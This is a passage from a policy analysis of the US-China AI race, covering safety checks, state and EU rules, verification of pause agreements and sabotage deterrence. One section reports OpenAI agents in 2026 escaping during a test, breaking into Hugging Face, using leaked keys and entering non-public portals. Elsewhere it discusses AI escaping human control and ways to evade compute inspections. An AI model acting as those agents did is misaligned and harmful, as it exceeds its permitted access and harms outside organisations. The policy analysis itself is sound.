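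Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only about six to nine months. Giving up the whole lead would provide at most nine of the 12 to 24 months he wants, and would leave the United States level with China. The lead is also hard to measure. A government that planned a nine-month delay when the true lead was four months would fall behind China without knowing it.

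Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's limit is based on the wrong lead. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China had 1 unit and the United States had 9, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI systems, 17 times as much as China.

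That figure is too generous, because several American companies compete and repeat each other's research, while Beijing could in principle pool its chips in one project. But even with a smaller ratio, a country that caps research but keeps its models in wide use gives up less than the number of months suggests.

Parrack also estimates that the leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, it could regain a lost month in little more than a month. But the American lead should then have grown by almost a month every month over the past few years, and it has not. Chinese laboratories probably make up much of the difference by copying. The estimated speed advantage is more plausible for a future in which AI does most of the research and copying is harder.

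### What a 30-day check would cost

How much a requirement delays developers depends heavily on what they may do while they wait. Suppose the United States leads a rival country by 180 days, both countries need 180 days to develop each generation of models, and a new American rule requires a 30-day check before release.

If the laboratory keeps training its next model during the check, it finishes each generation on the same day as it would have without the check, so its lead over Chinese laboratories stays at 180 days. The public gets every model 30 days later, which cuts the lead among released models to 150 days. That lead does not shrink further with later models, because releases are still 180 days apart. The armed forces need not wait if the government lets them use the model during the check.

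If each generation has to wait for the last one to pass its safety check, an American generation takes 210 days and a Chinese one still takes 180. The lead shrinks by 30 days with every generation and disappears after six, or about three and a half years. Faster progress would end the lead sooner. If a generation took only 60 days to develop, the same 30-day check would eliminate the lead in 18 months.

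Distillation changes the result again, because a Chinese developer can't train on a model's answers until it has access to the model. A later release therefore delays the copying too. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. If each day of delay to an American release delayed the next Chinese model by half a day, a 30-day delay would set the Chinese model back by 15 days.

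| During the check | Chinese timing that depends on American releases | Lead between laboratories after six generations | Lead among released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | None | 180 days | 150 days |
| Training continues | Half | 195 days | 165 days |
| The next model waits | None | 0 days | 30 days behind |
| The next model waits | Half | 105 days | 75 days |

In the second row, the check slightly increases the lead between laboratories. That result has limits, because distillers can find other models to copy and a company that already holds its models back for 30 days would gain nothing. The larger difference is between the first and third rows. Two laws that both require "a 30-day safety check" could leave the lead unchanged or eliminate it, depending on one clause about training.

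### Dangers that begin at home

When a developer loses control of an AI system, the developer's own country is likely to be among the first to suffer. American precautions can therefore protect the United States, a benefit that opponents of requirements overlook when they argue that such precautions simply help China.

Parrack lists what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026 besides breaking into Hugging Face. They used access keys they had found online to collect US census data, turned a German software wiki into a message board, and got into a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. None of this depended on China being ahead or involved.

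According to Parrack, the incidents also set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not have been slower overall. On average, a check that delays development by 30 days saves as much time as it takes if it has a 50% chance of preventing a 60-day pause.

This works only if the check comes early enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, before any release, so a rule about releases would not have applied to them. A requirement aimed at loss of control would have to cover what developers do with models internally, which would make it more useful and more expensive.

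American safety rules can still be beneficial even if, as a defender of Bessent's view could point out, a Chinese laboratory could cause a catastrophe that reaches America. If American projects carried a 4% risk and Chinese projects a 2% risk (again invented), halving the American risk would reduce the total from about 6% to 4%. The objection would be stronger if China were ahead, because American rules would then do little about the most capable and therefore most dangerous models.

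Military AI gives a government a similar reason to be careful. A drone that swerves into a pile of debris, as a Russian Lancet did in 2024, is no use to the army that launched it. Software used to advise commanders could start an unwanted war if it mistakes an exercise for an attack. An army can tolerate a high error rate in a foam drone that costs a few hundred dollars, particularly if it doesn't care whom the drone hits, so the argument from self-interest is weakest for drones like these, which Russia has used in Kharkiv. It is much stronger for expensive weapons and for advisory software.

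Theft is the other danger at home. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a state can steal a model's weights or a company's research methods overnight. Requiring developers to protect both would slow some researchers, who would have to work with restricted access and fewer outside tools, but that delay matters much less than losing the whole lead.

### Whether rules slow developers down

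*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest critique of the idea that countries must drop safety rules to win. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if the lead a country gains by deregulating lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than haste takes away.

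Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in a ranking by users' votes, and by February 2025 it was 1.7% ahead. Percentages on such a scale mean little, and the gap has probably widened again since then. But the American lead has stayed at a few months despite a huge advantage in chips. The same evidence can support the other side, because a lead that short is easy to lose. It also suggests that a Chinese lead would be hard to keep, which makes Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" less likely. The main exception is a future in which AI improves itself so fast that followers can't catch up by copying.

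On the second point Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision, and this reportedly cut the time needed for authorisation by 40%.
- The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration takes to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later.
- IBM says that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needs to clear outside data for use in AI by 58%.

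These cases show that a well-run check can be much faster than a badly run one, but not that a check is faster than no check, and ten months would be more than the whole American lead in AI. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. The drug example is still useful for designing AI requirements, because a 30-day check with too few testers could easily take 90 days. The 1992 reform introduced company fees that paid for more reviewers, and set targets for review times.

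The claim that rivals face no such delay is partly wrong. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls those rules "quite heavy-handed". According to the same paper, regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months, roughly six times as long as the check in the example above.

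The process later sped up, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Beijing had also softened the rules before they took effect by dropping a general licensing requirement from the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. China therefore faces competitive pressures too. Its checks apply to public services and mostly cover their content, so an American requirement for unreleased models would have no known Chinese equivalent.

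Abiri's third point, about security, is that dropping safeguards speeds up the spread of dangerous abilities, which adversaries get a few months after everyone else. The hacking skills of downloadable Chinese models suggest that Abiri is right about the delay. It is less clear that American rules would stop the spread, because a rival can develop the same abilities independently. The rules could at least stop American companies from handing those abilities over.

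### Who gains from the story of a race

The warning about China serves the interests of those who give it. Abiri notes that as early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for Senate testimony said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has invoked America's competition with China when arguing about copyright rules. Neither corporate breakups nor copyright has much to do with losing control of AI, so the argument's popularity doesn't depend on how well it fits the rule in question.

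People who want to slow down AI development can have interests too, as Karpf says of Anthropic. Such motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't refute it, so a company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China.

More worryingly, believing that there is a race may lead countries to start one. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of a race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this view, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

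The two philosophers think this picture leaves out most of the danger, since even the winner of a race could lose control of its AI or provoke a war. To account for that danger, suppose that if one or both countries race, each loses 1.5 points.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Now a country does better by holding back if its rival does too, and by racing if its rival races. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the rival's chance of racing is below 20%. So the danger of racing doesn't by itself justify restraint against a rival that is sure to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted in that case. But they deny that the rival is sure to race, and argue that each country influences the other's choice.

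Evidence about China's intentions therefore matters a great deal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This is compatible with Abiri's quotation of Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, because countries can want leading chips, factories and models without trying to build a superintelligence first. But an American official who expects a race will find plenty of Chinese statements to support that expectation, and a Chinese official who expects one can now quote Trump in support.

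Bauschard describes how a race could end badly even for the country that was winning it. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to build AI as capable as people, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. A large lead that made Washington feel safe could therefore push Beijing to act. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI systems will escape human control, yet assumes that China's will obey the state. If nobody can control these systems, a Chinese lead would be a disaster for China as well.

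### Sorting requirements by their effect on the lead

Some rules slow developers more than others, so when comparing the West with China, it is more useful to sort rules by how they affect the lead than to discuss "regulation" as a whole.

| Effect on the lead | Requirements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost little | Tests while training continues, incident reports, published safety policies, outside evaluators | They take staff time, but research doesn't wait for them |
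| Protect it | Security for weights and research methods, checks on customers, detection of distillation | They make the lead harder to steal or copy |
| Spend it | Caps on computing power for research, waiting periods before a new model can assist research, pauses | They slow the growth of capability on purpose |

The argument about China fails against the first two groups of requirements. A developer that reports a break-in within two weeks doesn't give Moonshot or DeepSeek any noticeable advantage. Security rules help keep American technology out of Chinese hands, so someone who worries about China should want more of them. Amodei wants governments to impose evaluators on every frontier company. This requirement belongs in the first group if the evaluators only watch and report, but in the third if they can stop training.

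The argument is strong against the third group. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 15% cap on computing power for capability research would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which is longer than the American lead. If China kept its pace, the delay would exceed Amodei's limit, and a government that adopted the cap alone would be betting that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models or that a computing advantage is enough. A two-week wait before each new model assists research would use up far less of the lead, and a careful government could try it and monitor the gap.

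The argument that safety requirements could help a rival get ahead applies only if the rival is capable and close. On present evidence, that is true of China but not of Russia or North Korea, which are not close to building the best models. The argument also doesn't settle rules about weapons. Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't slow the development of models, but it could make a unit lose a battle if the enemy jams the link to its drones. That risk is a reason to study jamming, and it doesn't depend on how many months separate American and Chinese chatbots.

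### California's two bills

The first big test of the argument was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state could have sued developers that broke these rules.

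OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in a letter that only the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it was so important to American competitiveness and national security. Other opponents feared that developers would stop publishing weights, because the bill made them responsible for some altered copies of their models. With hindsight, the second objection was the better argument about China, because Chinese companies have since become the leading publishers of open-weight models, and American rules that discouraged publication would have helped them do so.

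Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Rivalry with China was part of the campaign against the bill, but his veto message didn't mention China. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, report on new models and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law doesn't require audits, ban risky releases or make developers wait. Almost all of its requirements are the kind that burden developers little.

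So California kept the rules that the China argument hardly applies to and dropped the ones it might apply to. Lobbying and the worry about driving companies out of the state probably influenced this more than any estimate of the American lead. It is easy to answer the objection that the remaining rules help foreign competitors, but harder to argue that they offer much protection, since a developer could publish a weak policy, follow it faithfully and stay within the law.

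### The fight over state laws

China was much more prominent in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz had said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. OpenAI and Google had told the White House that differing state laws threatened American leadership, and Google had asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models.

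The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. In December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

China's progress is a reason to prefer one good national safety standard to fifty state ones, but it doesn't justify having none. Fifty different testing regimes would waste time without a proportionate gain in safety, and a single standard would be cheaper. The House moratorium, however, would have blocked state AI laws without putting a national safety standard in their place. It would also have blocked many rules that have nothing to do with the speed of frontier research, such as those on how employers use AI to choose between applicants.

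### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and its rules apply in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, credit and policing, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU's lawmakers later agreed to a delay.

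The Commission's most concrete reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. China played a smaller role than it did in Washington, and was usually mentioned alongside the United States as a competitor that Europe was falling behind. Abiri recalls that US Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

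Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy than on digital regulation. If Bradford is right, the delay will do little to help Europe catch up in AI.

The delay also did not change the part of the Act that matters most for the argument about China. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. This duty applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. A government with a large market can therefore impose requirements on foreign developers as well as its own, but only for models they want to sell there. It can't regulate a foreign laboratory that keeps its model in its own country or a foreign army that runs one on a sealed network.

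### The American access framework

The Trump administration had argued strongly against constraints, but it introduced one in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

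Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, but in this case the government used them to restrict an American developer at home. Rivalry with China can therefore lead to constraints on developers as well as arguments against such constraints. Early access to a model could also help the armed forces, which might use it or prepare defences against it before its public release.

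On the figures above, a 30-day review hardly slows US progress in the laboratory if training continues. The framework's unpublished details matter more. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell what the government tests for, what would make it block a model or how long a block could last. Companies can plan around a fixed 30-day review, but Anthropic's customers lost two models for 19 days without warning. Such uncertainty can delay developers more than a strict rule with a deadline.

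## Judging whether an agreement with rivals could hold

The United States could lose its lead if it paused for a long time while China carried on as before. If both countries paused, neither would gain on the other, and much of the case against slowing down would disappear. But each would need to know whether the other was keeping its word. So far the two countries have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to slow its development.

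### What the two governments have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, which would be hard to design because the software that handles nuclear orders is among a state's most secret. Neither leader would want a machine to make that decision anyway, so the statement is a poor guide to whether countries would keep agreements they could gain from breaking.

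The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a May summit in Beijing to hold a new round. Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. On 24 September, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that officials had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States.

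Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced a formal dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

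Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

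Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had also agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks which lorry to hit makes a military decision but hardly takes a major military action. The first wording would therefore rule out weapons like Russia's V2U, while the second would restrict almost no autonomous weapons.

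Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which does not mention a military agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now the agreement is a stated aim, and only one of the two governments is known to have stated it in this form.

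The two governments have therefore held at least one session of the dialogue, in September, but published no result. Another session was due in November, but neither government seems to have reported one. The leaders' meeting may have taken its place, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI in the summer got into a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The government sending the warning would also have to admit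 a failure, and the other would have to answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

An agreement to slow AI development would need a means of enforcement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one way to enforce a limit. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but the paper openly discusses what inspectors could miss.

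| Check | What inspectors would do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared computing power | Compare each country's list of chips with sales records | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles |
| Counted chips | Follow new chips from the factory and count those already installed | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspected data centres | Visit the sites and look for undeclared equipment | Hidden sites, and military ones that a state won't open |
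| Monitored training runs | Use monitoring on the chips to tell training from ordinary use | Tampering, and training spread over many small sites |

New chips are the easiest to track, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Most existing chips are in a few large data centres, which also helps. But a small error in the count could matter. If a country had 5 million AI chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, which Barnett says may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

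A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Estimates cited in the paper suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate, which inspectors could find, but only 28 at the fast rate, which they probably could not.

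Barnett therefore thinks that a limit lasting more than a few months would also require restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly about their work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so others might detect a secret programme if several of them dropped out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. Watching researchers would no longer be enough once AI could do the research itself.

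If the two countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would also shut down services that customers pay for, so a country would accept it only if it was very frightened.

Preventing a dangerous model is also much easier than getting rid of one. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that deleted its copies would have no way of proving it. Barnett therefore wants an agreement to stop development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or help to build one that could.

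### Why military software is harder to check

These methods would reveal little about a drone. The V2U's software runs on a module the size of a playing card, and an army could train it on a few ordinary computers. After the inspectors left, a technician could remove the step where a person approves an attack. Inspectors who count missiles don't have this problem, because a missile silo takes months to build.

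Even a state that is keeping to the agreement has a good reason to refuse such inspections. An inspector who read its targeting software would learn what the software recognises and how to fool it, and a rival could use that knowledge to win battles. With a large training run, inspectors can at least measure the computing power used without seeing the model.

An agreement could instead cover hardware that others can see. For example, it might require every armed drone to have a working radio link, and investigators could look for the modem in the wreckage after a battle. But jamming can cut the link, and finding a modem doesn't prove that anyone used it. The check would also come only after the drones had attacked.

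The best candidates for military agreements are promises that each side would want to keep even if nobody was checking, such as keeping nuclear launches under human control. A ban on drones that pick their own targets does not meet that standard, because an army losing radio contact with its drones has a strong reason to break it.

### How long a country could stop before its rival caught up

Inspectors would have to detect a secret training programme early enough for the other country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long that country would have, using a model of a leader and a follower six months behind. The paper extends Gan's earlier work on competing laboratories to rival countries.

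The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month. If the leader stops and the two rates stay constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose the follower is six steps behind and advances one step a month, gaining 0.8 by learning from the leader and 0.2 from its own research. Then δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, and the follower needs about 12 months to cover the six steps. It slows down along the way because there is less left to copy. Halfway through the distance, it gains only 0.4 steps a month from the leader, and its total speed is down to 0.6 steps a month.

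A leader six months ahead could therefore stop for almost a year. But the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In the model, they imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured for China. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in six months.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

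Suppose that both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that cheats in the second year of the pause has more chips than one that cheats on the first day, so it catches up faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year.

Monitoring has to deter cheating, and it costs money. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, but one that is caught gets 1 because the other country starts racing again. At these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%.

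The faster a party could cheat, the more intensive inspections must be. The table shows how the cost of inspection reduces the benefit of pausing.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

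The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.9 instead.

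Countries can make the agreement last longer by using the pause to remove more danger. If both commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. They could also stop adding AI chips. Gan's countdown advances only because computing power grows, so a freeze would stop it, though customers would get fewer AI services.

When rivals are more equal, the follower catches up sooner. A follower that had the leader's computing power and did all its own research would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement to hold at the baseline monitoring cost. Export controls on chips make an agreement easier to police by slowing the follower, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington wants one.

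### How far to trust the dates

The precise dates deserve little confidence. A 32% chance of getting caught makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a cheater would still have a 68% chance of success. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheater in time would need six times as much monitoring at the start. The burden of that monitoring would be 5.2 in Gan's units, more than three times the total gain from cooperating, which is 1.5.

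Gan also chose the payoffs without evidence. They assume a milder danger than the rest of the model, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, pausing has so little benefit that the agreement fails almost at once.

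The example also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win for the follower, but in Gan's own simulation the leader still reaches the final level of ability first after its scheduled restart. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and monitoring costs money but reveals no military secrets. On the other hand, the game covers one decision at a time, and countries that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly might have more reason to keep it.

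The more dependable result is that a country can keep its visible lead but lose the time it would need to respond. An agreement should therefore require faster detection the longer it lasts, or set an early date for restarting.

### How careful rules at home can raise the risk abroad

Gan also tests rules that the leader might adopt alone while the follower races. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development whenever the danger gets too high. Another is a lag that makes researchers use an older model. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and the lag lowers it to 68%, but these rules can make the world less safe when there is a rival.

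| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the follower carries on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Lag before research can use new models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then has time to catch up, so two dangerous projects run at once, one of them with weaker safety research. The pause and the limit on research cause more of the delay earlier, when the models are less dangerous and safety research still has time to produce useful results.

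The finding depends on the assumption, used in the middle column, that the AI of the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other country, for example by intervening to stop a catastrophe. If it can't, the follower's project remains dangerous however fast the leader goes, and the ceiling and the lag do very little good, though they are no longer worse than racing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is a much shorter version of the lag, so these figures are not a forecast of its effect.

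The same assumption affects the value of an agreement. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, barely better than the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. An agreement helps by allowing a longer pause, and a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%. But if the follower carries on alone after the leader has finished, the same 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk. A good agreement would therefore also have to cover what happens after the pause.

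### The five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agreement of this kind in detail. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only at audited sites, and research becomes transparent.

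A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If research capacity kept doubling every year, it would be 32 times as large by the end of the pause. In the six-step example above, that would cut the follower's catch-up time to less than a month. The comparison is rough because Plan A would pause development when AI is much more capable, but it suggests that the plan needs a limit on new chips, very cheap monitoring, or both.

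Plan A allows six years between the agreement and the pause. Inspectors could use that time to find out which methods work, and each country could see whether the other tolerated surprise visits before relying on them for its security. An emergency pause agreed after an accident would begin without this preparation.

Transparent research makes a secret project harder to hide, but it also helps the follower catch up, and once the two sides are equal, either one gets ahead as soon as it cheats. If a secret programme needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, Gan's agreement would hold until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were enough, the agreement could not start.

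### Deterring a race with threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative to inspections in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to achieve AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this would keep everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the major powers.

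The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The proposal has the advantage of requiring no treaty or trust, and it threatens a reckless leader as well as a reckless follower. It also lets a state begin with a reversible attack instead of going straight to war.

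Deterrence requires a line that both sides can recognise, but AI tends to improve in small steps. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a data centre looks the same from space whether it is training a superintelligence or a better chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large training run in 50 is a bid for dominance, and that spies detect 80% of these but also raise a false alarm about 5% of the others. Only about a quarter of their alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack ordinary projects.

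A successful attack might also achieve little. A company can restart a training run from a saved copy, and sabotage can't erase improved methods that researchers already know. Once a project has finished a model, attackers would have to destroy every copy of it. States that feared attack would bury their data centres or spread training over many sites, which would make both attacks and later inspections harder.

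The worst problem is escalation, because a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Beijing might not dare to carry out the threat, in which case the threat deters nobody, or Beijing might strike early because it feared losing the chance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to clarify the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities, which would reduce the danger but not remove it. An incident channel would also help, since an accidental failure in a training run could look like sabotage.

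The threat of sabotage would probably work better as a backstop to an agreement than as a replacement for one. Inspections could reduce false alarms, and a state that caught a cheater would have options besides restarting its own race. Without an agreement, the threat gives each country a reason to hide its work.

### Russia and North Korea outside an agreement

A pause would not need Russia or North Korea to sign at the start, since neither is close to training a frontier model. Under a limit on large training runs, Russia could keep sending drones that pick their own targets, and North Korea could keep using downloaded models for fraud and hacking.

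Russia and North Korea would become a bigger problem over a long pause. They could do more with their chips each year as training methods improved, and researchers who wanted to escape restrictions could move to Russia. China or the United States might also cheat by paying for a secret project in a country that inspectors could not enter. Barnett thinks that pressure or the threat of force could manage a few states that refuse to cooperate, but Russia and North Korea would be hard to threaten because they have nuclear weapons and are already under heavy sanctions.

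China has more influence over Russia and North Korea than the United States does. It is the main route by which Western chips reach Russia, and many North Korean hackers work from Chinese cities. An agreement could require China to stop the chip shipments and close the hacking operations, with the United States checking the results. This would test whether China was willing to give something up for the agreement, and compliance would be easier to observe than compliance with a promise about software.

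Theft is the quickest way for either state to obtain a frontier model. A pause could make theft more likely, because the best models would stay the best for years, giving thieves longer to steal them. A thief would need only a few servers to run a stolen copy, and could share it with others. Even if the government later agreed to delete the copy, nobody could verify that it had done so.

A stolen model would immediately give Russia or North Korea better hacking and perhaps help with weapons design. Neither would become an equal competitor at once, because a few dozen chips can run only a small number of copies, while American companies run millions of chips. This would change if the model could do AI research well enough to find training methods that need far less computing power. Washington and Beijing would then have to monitor small groups of chips all over the world, or expect one of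 the two to abandon the pause. They would be much more likely to avoid that choice if they secured their models' weights before agreeing to pause.
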